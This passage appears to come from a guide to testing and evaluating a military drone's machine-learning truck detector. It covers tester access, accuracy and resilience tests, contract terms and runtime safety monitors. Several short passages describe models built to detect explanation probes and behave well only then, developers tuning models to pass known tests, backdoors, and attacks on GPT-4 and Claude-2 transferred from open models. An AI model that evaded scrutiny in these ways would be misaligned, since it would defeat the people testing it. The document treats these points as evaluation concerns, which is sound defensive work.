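Access to training data is separate from the scale that runs from scores to parameters, since a contractor could hand over the network without the training pictures, or the pictures without the network. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise treats black-, grey- and white-box access as cumulative and puts training data, source code and internal results in a separate "outside-the-box" category. "Grey box" is a poor term for a contract because it has no settled meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for partial views of a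 model's inner workings. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), it means logs, prompts and other records of a system in use, without the weights or training data. Seif and colleagues apply it to a detector whose training pictures are public but too numerous for them to inspect. A contract that lists the files and permissions testers will receive avoids this ambiguity.

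What testers can learn also depends on how long they have access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it. It notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three days of full access could be less useful to the army than three months of access to scores.

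### Checking an accuracy claim from outside

In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) propose a way to check a developer's accuracy claim using only the system's inputs and outputs. Testers first write an ontology, a structured description of what can appear in the operating conditions and what properties it can have. They divide each property into ranges, and each permitted combination of ranges forms a cell, such as "truck, on snow, at dusk". They then estimate how often each cell will occur in service, draw test cases at random in those proportions and count the failures.

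Wiesbrock and Großmann take their rule for the size of a cell from conventional testing. Someone who tests car brakes may assume that any speed between 0 and 5 km/h will give the same result, so one test at 3.1 km/h also covers 4.9. This assumption, called the uniformity hypothesis, is too strong for a neural network, so they assume only that every case in a cell has the same *probability* of failure. If a detector misses canvas roofs more often than metal ones, the testers have to split the cell by roof type, which they can do only if they suspect that roof type matters or notice a pattern in the failures.

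The proportions can change the result more than the detector does. Suppose testers measure these failure rates:

| Setting | Failure rate | Share of year-round use | Share of a winter campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 4% | 80% | 30% |
| Woodland | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Snow | 40% | 5% | 50% |

The average failure rate is 18 per cent if each setting gets the same number of tests, 6.7 per cent if the settings are weighted by year-round use, and 23.2 per cent if they are weighted by use in the winter campaign. An army that keeps the rate for each setting can recalculate the average when its plans change. It could not do this with only a single accuracy figure from the contractor.

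Wiesbrock and Großmann's first experiment used an existing object detector and COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. They chose test pictures to include every combination of two, three or four labels, and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. The stricter the requirement, the less the test pictures resembled the training data, and none of these sets reproduced the developer's quality figures. Covering arrays deliberately over-represent rare cases, so this mismatch is no argument against using them to find faults. But the army should not compare the pass rate from nine such flights with the contractor's advertised accuracy.

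For the second experiment they trained a classifier on PETA, a set of pedestrian pictures labelled with attributes such as age. The developer's accuracy figure was about 95.5 per cent. Test sets that gave every combination of labels equal weight produced a significantly different figure. Matching the frequency of each label brought the result much closer to the developer's, whether the frequencies came from the dataset or from public statistics and the researchers' own experience. Allowing for links between labels brought it closer still. But every test set came from the training data, so the experiment shows that good weighting can recover a developer's figure from the developer's own pictures, not that the figure would hold for new ones.

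They also give a rule for when to stop testing. For a claimed failure rate of 5 per cent, give or take half a percentage point, in a single cell, they call for at least 9,326 tests with no more than 513 failures. The rule is meant to reject a false claim, and to confirm a true one, at least 80 per cent of the time. However, 513 failures is 5.5 per cent of the tests, so a detector with a true failure rate of 5.5 per cent would pass about half the time. The chance of passing drops to one in five only when the true rate reaches about 5.7 per cent. A buyer who needs a firm limit of 5.5 per cent would therefore need to allow fewer failures.

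Wiesbrock and Großmann generate more test cases by simulating three-dimensional scenes, as part of a German research project on railways. The right answers are known because the software placed every object. They accept that testing every cell this heavily would still take too many cases, and propose using an initial random sample to decide where further tests would be most useful.

A representative test can also be the wrong test for a military system, because many missions depend on very rare events. The Department of Defense warns that data matching typical conditions will not be enough in such cases and may even be counterproductive. Testers can use a weighted sample to check the accuracy claim, but this does not replace separate tests of rare, critical cases.

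### Combining cheap and costly tests

Seif and colleagues, who work at Purdue University, Virginia Tech and the Pentagon's operational test office, examine cases where one organisation builds a system and another tests it. The contractor regards its development data as proprietary, and the military may have realistic data that it cannot release. Contractor, developmental and operational tests also differ in fidelity (how accurately they represent the system and its surroundings), and their results are hard to combine.

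They recommend that developers share summaries of their test data and that everyone record the fidelity of each model and the conditions of each test. Testers should measure how results at one level of fidelity relate to results at another, and combine evidence from tests with different degrees of access. Researchers also need to develop computational methods for merging all of this information.

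Their example resembles the army's drone. One program finds people and vehicles in drone video, a second tracks them, and a third plots their positions on an overhead grid. A heatmap of missed and misplaced detections showed that most errors occurred near the edges of the picture. A contractor could share such a map without releasing training pictures, and the army would know to test the edges and keep targets near the centre. The team varied fidelity cheaply by blurring existing video and flying two commercial drones with cameras of different quality. They also compared video-game scenes with combat footage.

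Testers can combine cheap simulated tests with a few costly live ones. Suppose the detector finds 94 per cent of trucks across 5,000 simulated scenes. The army recreates 40 of those scenes with real trucks, and in these the detector finds 93 per cent in simulation and 85 per cent in flight. Subtracting that gap of 8 percentage points from 94 gives an estimate of 86 per cent for live performance across all the scenes. This estimate is better than one from the simulation or the flights alone, provided the 40 scenes are a fair sample. If the gap is much wider in snow and none of the 40 flights included snow, the correction will be too small for snowy scenes. Seif and colleagues point to Bayesian methods, which update a probability as evidence arrives, as a more thorough way to do this, but they have yet to offer a worked method for defence systems.

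### Explaining individual decisions

A detector might recognise trucks by the tyre tracks beside them. It would work well on soft ground and badly on tarmac, and testing it only on soft ground would not reveal the problem. The Department of Defense therefore wants evidence that a model reaches its answers for the right reasons, and describes several ways to estimate which parts of an input influenced an output.

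A saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. It shows the size of the gradient at each pixel, so making an exact map requires the model's parameters. If the brightest pixels lie on the tyre tracks, the army has reason to worry that the model relies on them.

Shapley values divide a model's score among the features that contributed to it. Suppose a picture scores 0.1 with neither the wheels nor the cargo cover visible, 0.5 with only the wheels, 0.3 with only the cover, and 0.9 with both. The wheels add 0.4 if they appear first and 0.6 if they appear after the cover, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The cover adds 0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.3. Together they account for the full rise of 0.8. The calculation requires a score for every combination of features, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. The version in the Department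 of Defense's guidebook is even more demanding because testers retrain the model for each combination, so they need the training data and the means to train. Common software tools instead hide or replace features in the input and query the finished model. This requires only scores, but it measures something slightly different because the model has already learned from all the features.

Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, or LIME, also work from outside the model. The tester makes many copies of one picture, each with different patches hidden, and records the detector's score for each. The software then fits a linear equation to these results, with one coefficient per patch. If the coefficient is 0.35 for the tracks and 0.05 for the truck's cab, the tracks affected the score more in that picture. The equation describes the detector's behaviour only for that picture and close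 variants of it. The method works best when the detector gives a continuous score rather than a yes or no.

The evidence is discouraging on whether outside methods give faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect how the model reached its answer. Casper and colleagues cite research in which many black-box techniques could not reliably identify which features caused an output. Other studies showed that an adversary can manipulate explanation methods to make a harmful decision look innocent. One way is to build a model that detects the odd, patched inputs these tools generate and behaves well only on those. The reasons language models give for their answers also tend not to match how they reached them. Access to gradients gives testers more methods, but Casper and colleagues call the tools for reading a model's internal representations imperfect.

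An explanation is therefore most useful as a hypothesis for another test. If LIME highlights the tracks, soldiers can sweep them away and the crew can fly again. If the score then drops sharply, the army has evidence, independent of LIME, that the model relies on the tracks.

### The argument over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that tests from outside are inadequate for a rigorous audit. Testers miss unusual failures and backdoors, and they cannot examine one component separately, such as the filter that discards weak detections. Their choice of queries biases the results, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. When testers find a failure, they can tell the engineers little about its cause.

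In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a blogger whose company audits algorithms, disputes nearly all of this. The company's auditors use all the historical records they can get, so they can see how a system treated real people without inventing inputs. In mathbabe's view, an audit should determine *whether* something is going wrong, and the people who repair it should find the cause. Mathbabe also holds that a system's reasoning does not matter if it consistently passes a good set of tests.

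This reply is strongest for systems with a long record of real decisions. A new drone has no such record, and an enemy will try to fight the next war differently from the last. The purpose of the test also matters. Operational testing resembles mathbabe's idea of an audit, but developmental testing has to lead to repairs, so it suffers far more when testers cannot see inside the model.

Testers need to test a system from outside even when they have full access to it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because queries produce direct evidence of how the particular system behaves. Flying the drone tests the network installed on it, even if the contractor's documents describe an older version.

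Suppliers have serious reasons for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can use detailed output probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design. Someone who evaluates several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them, and supervising outsiders takes up skilled staff's time. If the model is part of a weapon, an enemy could also use leaked parameters to calculate a disguise for its trucks. However, secrecy only partly protects against such attacks. Casper and colleagues report that researchers created several of the most effective attacks on the language models GPT-4 and Claude-2 by designing them on an open model and then transferring them.

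The contractor could allow deeper tests by letting the army run its own programs on the network through an interface that prevents copying. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. In another version, testers develop their programs on a mock model and dataset, then submit them to run on the real ones. Such interfaces are hard to design because some outputs that look harmless would let a tester reconstruct the model's parameters.

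Supervised work on the supplier's premises is more flexible. Army engineers could examine the detector in a secure room at the contractor's site and leave with only their results. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Charnock and colleagues add safeguards such as temporary accounts, escorts, logs of every action and a single liaison officer. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would govern how the engineers use what they remember.

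In a defence purchase, the room must also protect the buyer's secrets. The army could not simply load its independent test pictures onto the contractor's computers, because the developers must not see them. The army would also have to confirm that the network in the room is the same one that is on the drone, for example by comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two files.

### What to secure before award

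The army has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Data rights are the government's rights to use technical data and software, and much of the standard American contract language on them predates the recent spread of machine learning. The Department of Defense warns that "data" in these clauses may not include training, validation and test sets, and that "software" may not include the trained model. The main federal purchasing rules are also based on the presumption that the government will not generally want to pay for data. Agreements outside those rules leave more room to negotiate.

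The following terms for the detector draw on the department's advice.

| Term | What the contract could require | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights | Definitions of "data" and "software" that name the pictures, labels and trained network, with permission to share them with test agencies | Independent checks without a dispute over ownership |
| Training and test data | Copies or supervised inspection, plus a record of sources, labelling, synthetic pictures and how the contractor divided the sets | Searches for gaps, errors and overlap with the army's own tests |
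| Model and data cards | A card for each version giving the model's purpose and known faults, and another describing its training data | Comparison of test results with what the contractor knew |
| Monitoring hooks | Recording of the input pixels, scores and model version on the drone | Replay and diagnosis of failures |
| Right to retest | Notice of each new version, access to the old and new ones, and permission to repeat any test | Evidence about the version in service |

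The Department of Defense says that a well-written model card should let testers trace performance from requirements to output. Because the contractor writes the card, the army would still need enough data to check its most important claims. Casper and colleagues note that an auditor learns much less from a card than from full training and test records.

Developers often remove monitoring equipment before fielding a system. The department recommends considering whether to keep it, as airliners carry flight recorders, because retraining changes a model's performance by an unpredictable amount. On a small drone, though, the equipment adds weight and uses battery power, so the designers need to know early whether it will stay.

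Buyers pay more for openness, and the department suggests that they might invite bids at different levels of it. Suppose a contractor offers the sealed detector for $10 million, or the same detector with its training data for $11.5 million. If the data would let the army cancel $2 million of test flights, the open version is cheaper overall. Testers have to estimate this saving, because contracting staff can see the price of the data but may not know how much more testing would cost without it. Testers can raise the subject as early as the first request for information from industry.

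### Agreeing on requirements that tests can settle

Access is of little use if the two sides disagree about what counts as a pass. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023) describes Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE), a process and software library for agreeing on the criteria. The US Army's AI Integration Center and academic partners developed it to address poor communication between teams. For example, a developer might deliver an accurate model that runs too slowly for the system around it.

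The developers and the model's users first negotiate about accuracy. The developers then train and test the model until it beats an agreed baseline. Next, the two sides negotiate the needs of the whole system, including robustness and computing costs. They record these needs in a specification, which lists the properties the model must have. For each property, the developers choose a measurement and a validator, a small program that checks whether the result falls within an acceptable range. The software stores the results and then produces a report.

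For the detector, one property might be speed, measured as the time taken to process each picture on the drone's own processor. The validator would accept anything under 0.2 seconds in 99 of 100 pictures. The army could run this check on the sealed package. Checking a property of the training data would need the access described above, so writing the specification can show the army which data rights it lacks while there is still time to negotiate them.

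Two rounds of negotiation also suit machine learning, because teams often discover what a model can do only after training several. The Department of Defense warns that fixing the evaluation criteria too early can obstruct this work. But in a contract between separate organisations, a second negotiation may reopen the price, so the parties should agree at the start which thresholds can change and who decides. Maffey and colleagues had not evaluated MLTE empirically when they published it, so they could not say whether it prevents the failures that led them to develop it.

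### American contract terms and law

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many US agencies buy from, drafted a standard clause for AI contracts in general, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring's alert *AI for Government* (2026) explained that the clause covered intellectual property, data use, system changes and performance, and would override a seller's commercial licence.

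After strong objections from industry, GSA published a narrower version of the clause in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that this version applies to large language models that process government data, and that it also places duties on model developers who have not signed the main contract. It was still a proposal on 20 July, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The drone purchase would fall outside the revised clause because the detector is not a language model.

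Section 1533 of Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders a standard framework for assessing and approving AI models, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. Section 6602 is more relevant to the problem of access. It directs the intelligence agencies to develop model contract terms that address technical data rights, reduce dependence on proprietary information and favour interoperability, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. An army buying a drone could borrow those terms, though the section does not direct it to.

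The operational test manual's rule on access to training data binds the programme manager, so the contractor has to comply only if the contract requires it. In its defence bill for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a broader rule that would make contractors justify restrictions on technical data. The effect on a machine-learning supplier would depend on whether "technical data" includes the training images and the trained model.

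## How is resilience tested?

The army can run most resilience tests on the contractor's sealed package, because testers only have to disturb the inputs and time the outputs. But resilience is harder to measure than accuracy. Besides the pictures and correct answers used in an accuracy test, a resilience test needs a disruption, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong, from a cracked lens to a dead battery at the command post. The detector may also fail without any visible sign, because a neural network calculates a score for every picture, and that score can be high even for a picture unlike anything in the training data. Recovery also depends on whether the crew notice the problem and what they can use instead, such as binoculars or a second drone.

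### Measuring a disruption

Suppose the detector normally finds 0.90 of the trucks in view. Smoke cuts this to 0.45 for 40 minutes. The air then clears, but soot on the lens holds the rate at 0.85 for the next 20 minutes. The average over the hour is (40 × 0.45 + 20 × 0.85) ÷ 60 = 0.58, about 65 per cent of normal.

*To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* (2021) suggests an average of this kind for systems under computer attack, taken over a representative mission. Weisman, Kott and Vandekerckhove (2023), in *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience*, describe the usual version as a ratio of two areas, one under the curve of disrupted performance and one under the curve of normal performance. They call such measures reasonable but say that they reveal little about the underlying processes. Three very different hours can produce the same average:

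| What happens during the hour | Average | Lowest rate | Time below 0.70 | Rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 for 40 minutes, then 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 40 min | 0.85 |
| Total failure for about 21 minutes, then 0.90 | 0.58 | 0 | 21 min | 0.90 |
| 0.58 throughout, with no recovery | 0.58 | 0.58 | 60 min | 0.58 |

If a convoy passes during a total failure, the detector reports none of it. At a detection rate of 0.45, the chance of missing all ten trucks in a convoy is only about 0.25 per cent, provided the misses are independent. A commander watching for convoys would therefore choose the first detector, while one who needs accurate counts for most of the hour might choose the second.

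The average also depends on when measurement ends. If the rate stays at 0.85, the same 40 minutes of smoke give an average of 65 per cent of normal over one hour, 80 per cent over two and 93 per cent over a day. A contract that requires "80 per cent resilience" therefore has to state the period, and preferably also the lowest acceptable rate, the longest acceptable outage and the level after recovery. The contract also needs a separate limit on false reports, because this measure does not include them.

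Testers should also record what people did during the outage. If the crew took 25 minutes to notice a fault, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to restart the software, a faster restart would save at most 5 minutes, while a warning light might save up to 25.

Weisman and Kott, of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Vandekerckhove try to separate damage from recovery with a model. In it, *F* is performance as a share of normal, *M* is the strength of the attack and *B* is the strength of the defences. Performance changes at the rate *B*(1 − *F*) − *MF*. If *M* and *B* stay constant, performance settles at *B* ÷ (*B* + *M*), and it settles faster when *B* + *M* is larger. If a system settles at half its normal performance, *B* equals *M*, but that level alone does not show whether both are weak or both are strong.

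Estimating the model's parameters from test data proved difficult. Weisman and colleagues simulated ten runs of 60 observations each, with known parameter values, and fitted the model to the average. The fitted curve followed the data well, but the fit gave the initial strength of the defences as 0.54 when the true value was 0.30, and it greatly overestimated how quickly the attack faded. A recovery curve that fits the data well may therefore not show whether the equipment recovered or the disturbance went away. The army can reduce this ambiguity by holding the disturbance steady for a known time.

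### Degrading the sensor in steps

Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021), in *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, recommend plotting a model's performance against the size of a disturbance. They look for graceful degradation, meaning that performance falls gradually as the disturbance grows. They would accept a slightly lower score on undisturbed data if the model withstands much larger disturbances before its performance drops below the required level.

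*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) added synthetic fog at ten strengths to colour video of small drones filmed from the ground. The drones stayed in the same places in every version, so the original labels remained correct. The team trained one detector on clear images and another, of the same design, on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, and repeated each training run three times.

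The score in the table is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. A detector scores higher by finding more targets, making fewer false reports and drawing tighter boxes around the targets. The "straight line" columns give the scores that a tester would predict from the clear and thickest-fog results alone.

| Fog strength | Trained on clear pictures: measured | Straight line | Trained on clear and foggy pictures: measured | Straight line |
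|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clear) | 0.567 | – | 0.515 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.373 | 0.372 | 0.496 | 0.364 |
| 0.07 | 0.188 | 0.295 | 0.463 | 0.304 |
| 0.10 | 0.066 | 0.178 | 0.365 | 0.214 |
| 0.12 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.243 | 0.153 |
| 0.14 | 0.022 | – | 0.093 | – |

At a fog strength of 0.10, one detector scores more than five times as high as the one trained on clear pictures. A buyer who tested only clear air and the thickest fog would miss this difference and expect the two to perform about equally. If the buyer needed a score of at least 0.30, the detector trained on clear pictures would fail at a fog strength between 0.05 and 0.06, and the other between 0.11 and 0.12. The more tolerant detector scores 9 per cent lower in clear air.

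Levy Birkental and colleagues conclude that the steepest drop comes at the onset of fog. However, their first step covers 0.05 on the fog scale, and each later step covers only 0.01. Per unit of fog, the score falls fastest between 0.05 and 0.07. They tested nothing between 0 and 0.05, so how the score changes within that range is unknown. The detector trained with fog also had an advantage, because the same formula produced its training fog and its test fog. It could do worse in real fog.

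At a strength of 0.07, the version of the detector trained on clear pictures found 38 per cent of the drones, down from 92 per cent in clear air. Its remaining correct boxes were about as well placed as before, but its confidence in most targets fell below the reporting threshold. An operator cannot tell these missed drones from an empty sky, because the screen looks the same in both cases. A detector that fails in this way needs another source of warning, such as a separate measurement of visibility.

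Tests can also cover disturbances other than fog and sensors other than colour video. *WiSE-OD* (2025) tests infrared detectors against noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost and changes in brightness and contrast. Each disturbance needs its own curve, because a detector that copes with blur may not cope with frost.

Testers can alter a system's input data or expose the system to real disturbances. Blurring a stored picture is cheap and easy to repeat, but it misses the effects that flying with a dirty lens would have on the autofocus and the crew. Brown and colleagues recommend testing against real disturbances where possible, because it can be hard to relate a change in the data to a real event.

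Jamming the drone's satellite positioning makes its reported positions wrong but leaves its pictures unchanged, so it needs a different measurement. If the drone's estimate of its own position drifts by 1 metre a second, its reports are 120 metres out after two minutes. Testers have to compare the reported map positions with the real ones at several strengths of jamming, and check whether the drone corrects itself when the signal returns. They can imitate the jamming by changing the position readings inside the software. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a test interface that can alter sensor readings and inject software faults, but warns that such injections may not capture the full complexity of real conditions.

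### Inputs unlike the training data

The detector may meet a familiar truck in fog, or a type of truck missing from its training data. To test the second kind of change, Brown and colleagues suggest building extra test sets from new sensors, new threats or new surroundings, and ordering them by their distance from the training data. Standard statistical measures of this distance exist, but subject experts may need to devise their own. The evaluator can then set a lower pass mark for the more distant sets. For example, the army might require the detector to find 85 per cent of trucks from a country whose vehicles resemble those in the training pictures, and 60 per cent from one whose vehicles do not.

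The Department of Defense's operational test manual also says the testers' independent data should allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. For the drone, these could include a black frame, a frozen picture or half an image. The system should usually respond by detecting nothing and sending a fault message.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to flag them during use. A simple version measures a few properties of each picture, such as brightness, contrast and the number of sharp edges. It compares these measurements with those of the training pictures and raises an alarm if the nearest match is too far away. If the army doesn't have the training pictures, it could compare new pictures with ones on which the machine-learning system has already done well.

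The alarm threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the army sets it so that 5 per cent of familiar pictures trigger a false alarm. A drone that processes five pictures a second would raise a false alarm about every four seconds, and the crew would soon switch the alarm off. Requiring several alarms in a row before alerting the crew would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

Unfamiliar inputs are also not always the ones a system gets wrong, so an alarm that flags them can miss many failures. For example, a detector might fail on 4 per cent of 900 pictures of open road and 40 per cent of 100 pictures of snow, giving 36 failures on the road and 40 in snow. If an alarm flags 5 per cent of the road pictures and 80 per cent of the snow pictures, but within each group is no more likely to flag wrong answers than right ones, it will catch about 2 of the road failures and 32 of the snow failures.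 That is only 34 of the 76 failures.

Developers can use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold. They run the alarm on past cases and choose the threshold that gives the error rate they want. That rate also holds for new cases if they resemble the past ones. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) applies the method to alerts for test pilots and calibrates them on simulated flights, so the error rate would hold in the air only if the simulated flights resembled real ones. For the same reason, the army should test an alarm on kinds of unfamiliar picture that its developers did not use to set the threshold.

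### Testing without the right answers

Armies have plenty of exercise footage that nobody has labelled. Metamorphic tests, such as turning a picture upside down and counting the trucks again, can still reveal some of the errors in it. Testers of the drone could also use relations such as these:

| Change to the input | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Move the edges of the crop 50 pixels to the left | Every box moves 50 pixels to the right |
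| Add light fog | No truck appears that was absent before |
| Send the same frame twice | The same detections both times |
| Remove one frame in ten from a video | Almost the same list of trucks at the end |

Comparing a system's outputs for a picture and an altered copy can put a lower limit on its error rate. Suppose the army runs a truck-counting system on 1,000 overhead pictures and a rotated copy of each, and the counts differ in 60 pairs. Then at least 60 of the 2,000 counts, or 3 per cent, are wrong. The true rate could be much higher, because the comparison misses cases where the system gives the same wrong count for both pictures.

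The relation being tested must be sound. Rotating a picture gives a realistic image if the camera points straight down, but if the camera points sideways, the trucks appear to be on a vertical wall, and a failure on that image would mean little. Brown and colleagues suggest testing for properties such as invariance to rotation or scale only where the application requires them. Testers also need to set a tolerance, because a truck whose score falls from 0.51 to 0.49 may drop off the list of detections without this indicating a serious weakness.

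The Department of Defense's manual names two related techniques, differential testing and fuzz testing. In differential testing, the army gives the same footage to two detectors, and people examine only the pictures on which the detectors disagree. This misses any mistakes the detectors share, which are likely to be common if their developers used the same public pictures. In fuzz testing, a program sends large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether the software crashes. To test resilience, the testers should also time how long the software takes to recover.

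### Losing the radio link

When the link between a drone and its command post fails, the detection rate on the drone can stay at 0.90 while the officer at the post receives nothing. Testers therefore need to measure what reaches the officer, and when. They might cut the link for five seconds, two minutes and half an hour, then repeat the test with a weak link that loses one message in three.

The last position report before a break in contact soon becomes misleading, because a truck travelling at 30 km/h moves 1 kilometre in two minutes. The screen should therefore show the age of each report. Testers can watch whether busy officers notice the age or send someone to the truck's old position.

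The system's behaviour when the link returns needs a separate test. Suppose the drone stores one report every three seconds during a 30-minute break, or 600 in total. The restored link carries two messages a second, and the drone sends the oldest first while new reports keep joining the queue. Clearing the backlog takes six minutes, and until then the officer sees only old reports. Sending the newest first would fix this, but the command system might then receive events out of order. The army also has to specify what the drone should do when it has no contact, such as continue, circle or fly home, because otherwise testers cannot judge its behaviour.

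### When is a simulator valid?

Simulation lets testers create disruptions that would be too dangerous, rare or costly to test in flight. American policy requires officials to accredit each simulation for a specific use, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems. Approval for one use therefore does not carry over to another, which matters especially when a learned model replaces older software.

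Suppose the army already has an accredited simulator for the hand-written route planner described earlier. The planner uses slopes, bridges and road surfaces, so the simulator must represent those accurately, but it can show trees as green cones. The detector processes every pixel and may respond to details that no one thought to simulate, such as sensor noise, the softness of shadows or the tyre tracks beside a truck. It could perform better in the simulator than in the field because the images are unnaturally clean, or worse because it has never had cone-shaped trees as input.

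The scores in the fog experiment depended heavily on how the fog was distributed. Levy Birkental and colleagues made it thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were, regardless of the drones' real distance. They state that this is a repeatable way to degrade a picture, not an accurate model of depth. When they spread the fog evenly at the same average depth, the detector trained on clear pictures scored 0.492 instead of 0.373 at the lightest strength, and 0.114 instead of 0.022 at the heaviest. The curve had a similar shape both times, so the experiment supports the finding of a sharp early decline better than it supports any particular score.

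Matching average failure rates is also not enough to validate a simulator. Suppose the army recreates 200 live scenes in simulation, and the detector misses the truck in 20 of the live scenes and 20 of the simulated ones. Both rates are 10 per cent. But if only 4 scenes produce a miss in both, the simulator barely does better than chance, which would give about 2. It might support an estimate of the average failure rate, but it would be a poor guide to which conditions cause failure, which resilience testers need to know.

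The simulator must also run the same version of the model that will be used in flight. Developers often compress a network to fit a small processor, and the Department of Defense's manual tells testers to consider how compression or conversion affects the network. After a model is retrained, testers need to compare simulated and real results again, because the new model may rely on details that the old one did not use and that the simulator reproduces inaccurately.

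### Runtime assurance

Some failures will get through any test programme, so designers may add protection that works during use. In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks a learned component's behaviour and switches control to a simpler, more dependable component if the learned one appears unsafe. Suppose the army's drone also has a learned steering controller that keeps trucks in view. The simpler controller might make the drone climb to a safe height and circle. A monitor that tracks the drone's speed, height and distance from obstacles can work even if the learned controller is a black box.

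The Department of Defense suggests that a monitor could check whether the system's situation or the input was rare during training, whether the output lies outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change in the input would greatly change the output. The last check can be slow. If the monitor tries ten altered copies of each picture and each copy takes 0.2 seconds on the drone's processor, the check adds two seconds per picture.

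If 1 steering decision in 1,000 is unsafe and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those, it misses the other 5 per cent, or 1 decision in 20,000. At one decision a second, an unsafe decision gets through about every five and a half hours of flight.

This estimate depends on how the 95 per cent catch rate was measured. If testers injected 200 known faults and the monitor caught 190, the true catch rate for faults of the same kinds could plausibly lie anywhere between 91 and 98 per cent. At 91 per cent, about 1 decision in 11,000 would be unsafe and go uncaught. New kinds of failure could lower the catch rate much further. If half the unsafe decisions in service are of a kind that the monitor catches only 20 per cent of the time, the overall catch rate falls from 95 to 57.5 per cent, and about 1 decision in 2,350 is unsafe and goes uncaught. This is a real risk when the monitor and the controller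 use the same camera, since dirt on the lens can cause errors in both at once.

False handovers matter too. If the monitor rejects 1 per cent of safe decisions, it will make about ten unnecessary handovers for every necessary one, and the drone will be safe but spend much of its time circling.

The guidebook on AI-enabled systems tells testers to verify that the monitor is reliable, that control passes to the simpler component and back in time, and that this component performs the mission adequately when it takes over. It also tells them to look for harmful interactions between the parts and to check that the platform can power and cool them. If a person is the fallback, testers must also assess that person's attention, fatigue and reaction time. The newer guidebook on autonomous systems adds that the boundary between safe and unsafe states is hard to define when many conditions affect it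 at once.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a related system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The software continually predicts whether the aircraft could still make a level 180-degree turn without breaking a limit. Far from any limit, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. Closer in, the software mixes them with the commands for the turn, giving the turn more weight as the margin shrinks. For example, if the pilot asks for a roll of 40 degrees a second towards a boundary, the turn requires 20 degrees a second away from it, and each has equal weight, the software commands a roll of 10 degrees a second towards the boundary.

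The pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, the load felt in a hard manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues report success at all 14 test points over five flights. In one test, the aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet despite the pilot's efforts to leave that range. But in others, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g, because the software limited the commanded g-force and the aircraft overshot that command. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the software.

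These flights are good evidence that the approach can work on a fast, full-sized aircraft. They are weaker evidence about supervising AI, because a human was flying, and a neural network might send rapidly changing commands that no pilot would. The mathematical guarantee also rests on a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. There were only 14 successes, which would leave an upper bound of 19 per cent on the failure rate even if they had been random trials.

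Keeping an aircraft safe is also different from keeping its mission going. The drone could, for example, avoid every tree while searching the wrong valley. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller does not need to do everything the learned one does. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated vehicles that received faulty high-level commands, and found that safety checks on the vehicle alone did not keep the mission correct.

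A resilience test of the drone should therefore count the time it spends on its fallback. If the drone circles for 10 minutes in an hour and reports no trucks during that time, its average detection rate over the hour falls from 0.90 to 0.75, even if every handover was correct and the drone didn't crash.

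## Why is interoperability hard to test, and how is it done?

A drone that keeps working through smoke and jamming must also be useful to the command post at the other end of the radio link. Interoperability between the two has three levels. At the format level, messages arrive complete and in the agreed layout. At the meaning level, both systems interpret the contents the same way. At the task level, the drone, the command system and the officer together find the trucks they are looking for.

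Conventional conformance tests mainly check the format of messages. A program compares each message with a written specification, checking, for example, that latitude comes before longitude, that the object's class is on an agreed list and that the score is between 0 and 1. It can check thousands of messages quickly and give each a clear pass or fail. But a message such as "truck, 0.87" doesn't show whether the sender and receiver agree on what 0.87 means.

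| Level | What testers do | A fault they could find in the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Compare messages with the specification | The message has no score |
| Meaning | Send known scenes and compare what each system records | The two systems use "tank" for different vehicles |
| Task | Run the whole chain with real users and count correct decisions | Real targets never reach the officer's screen |

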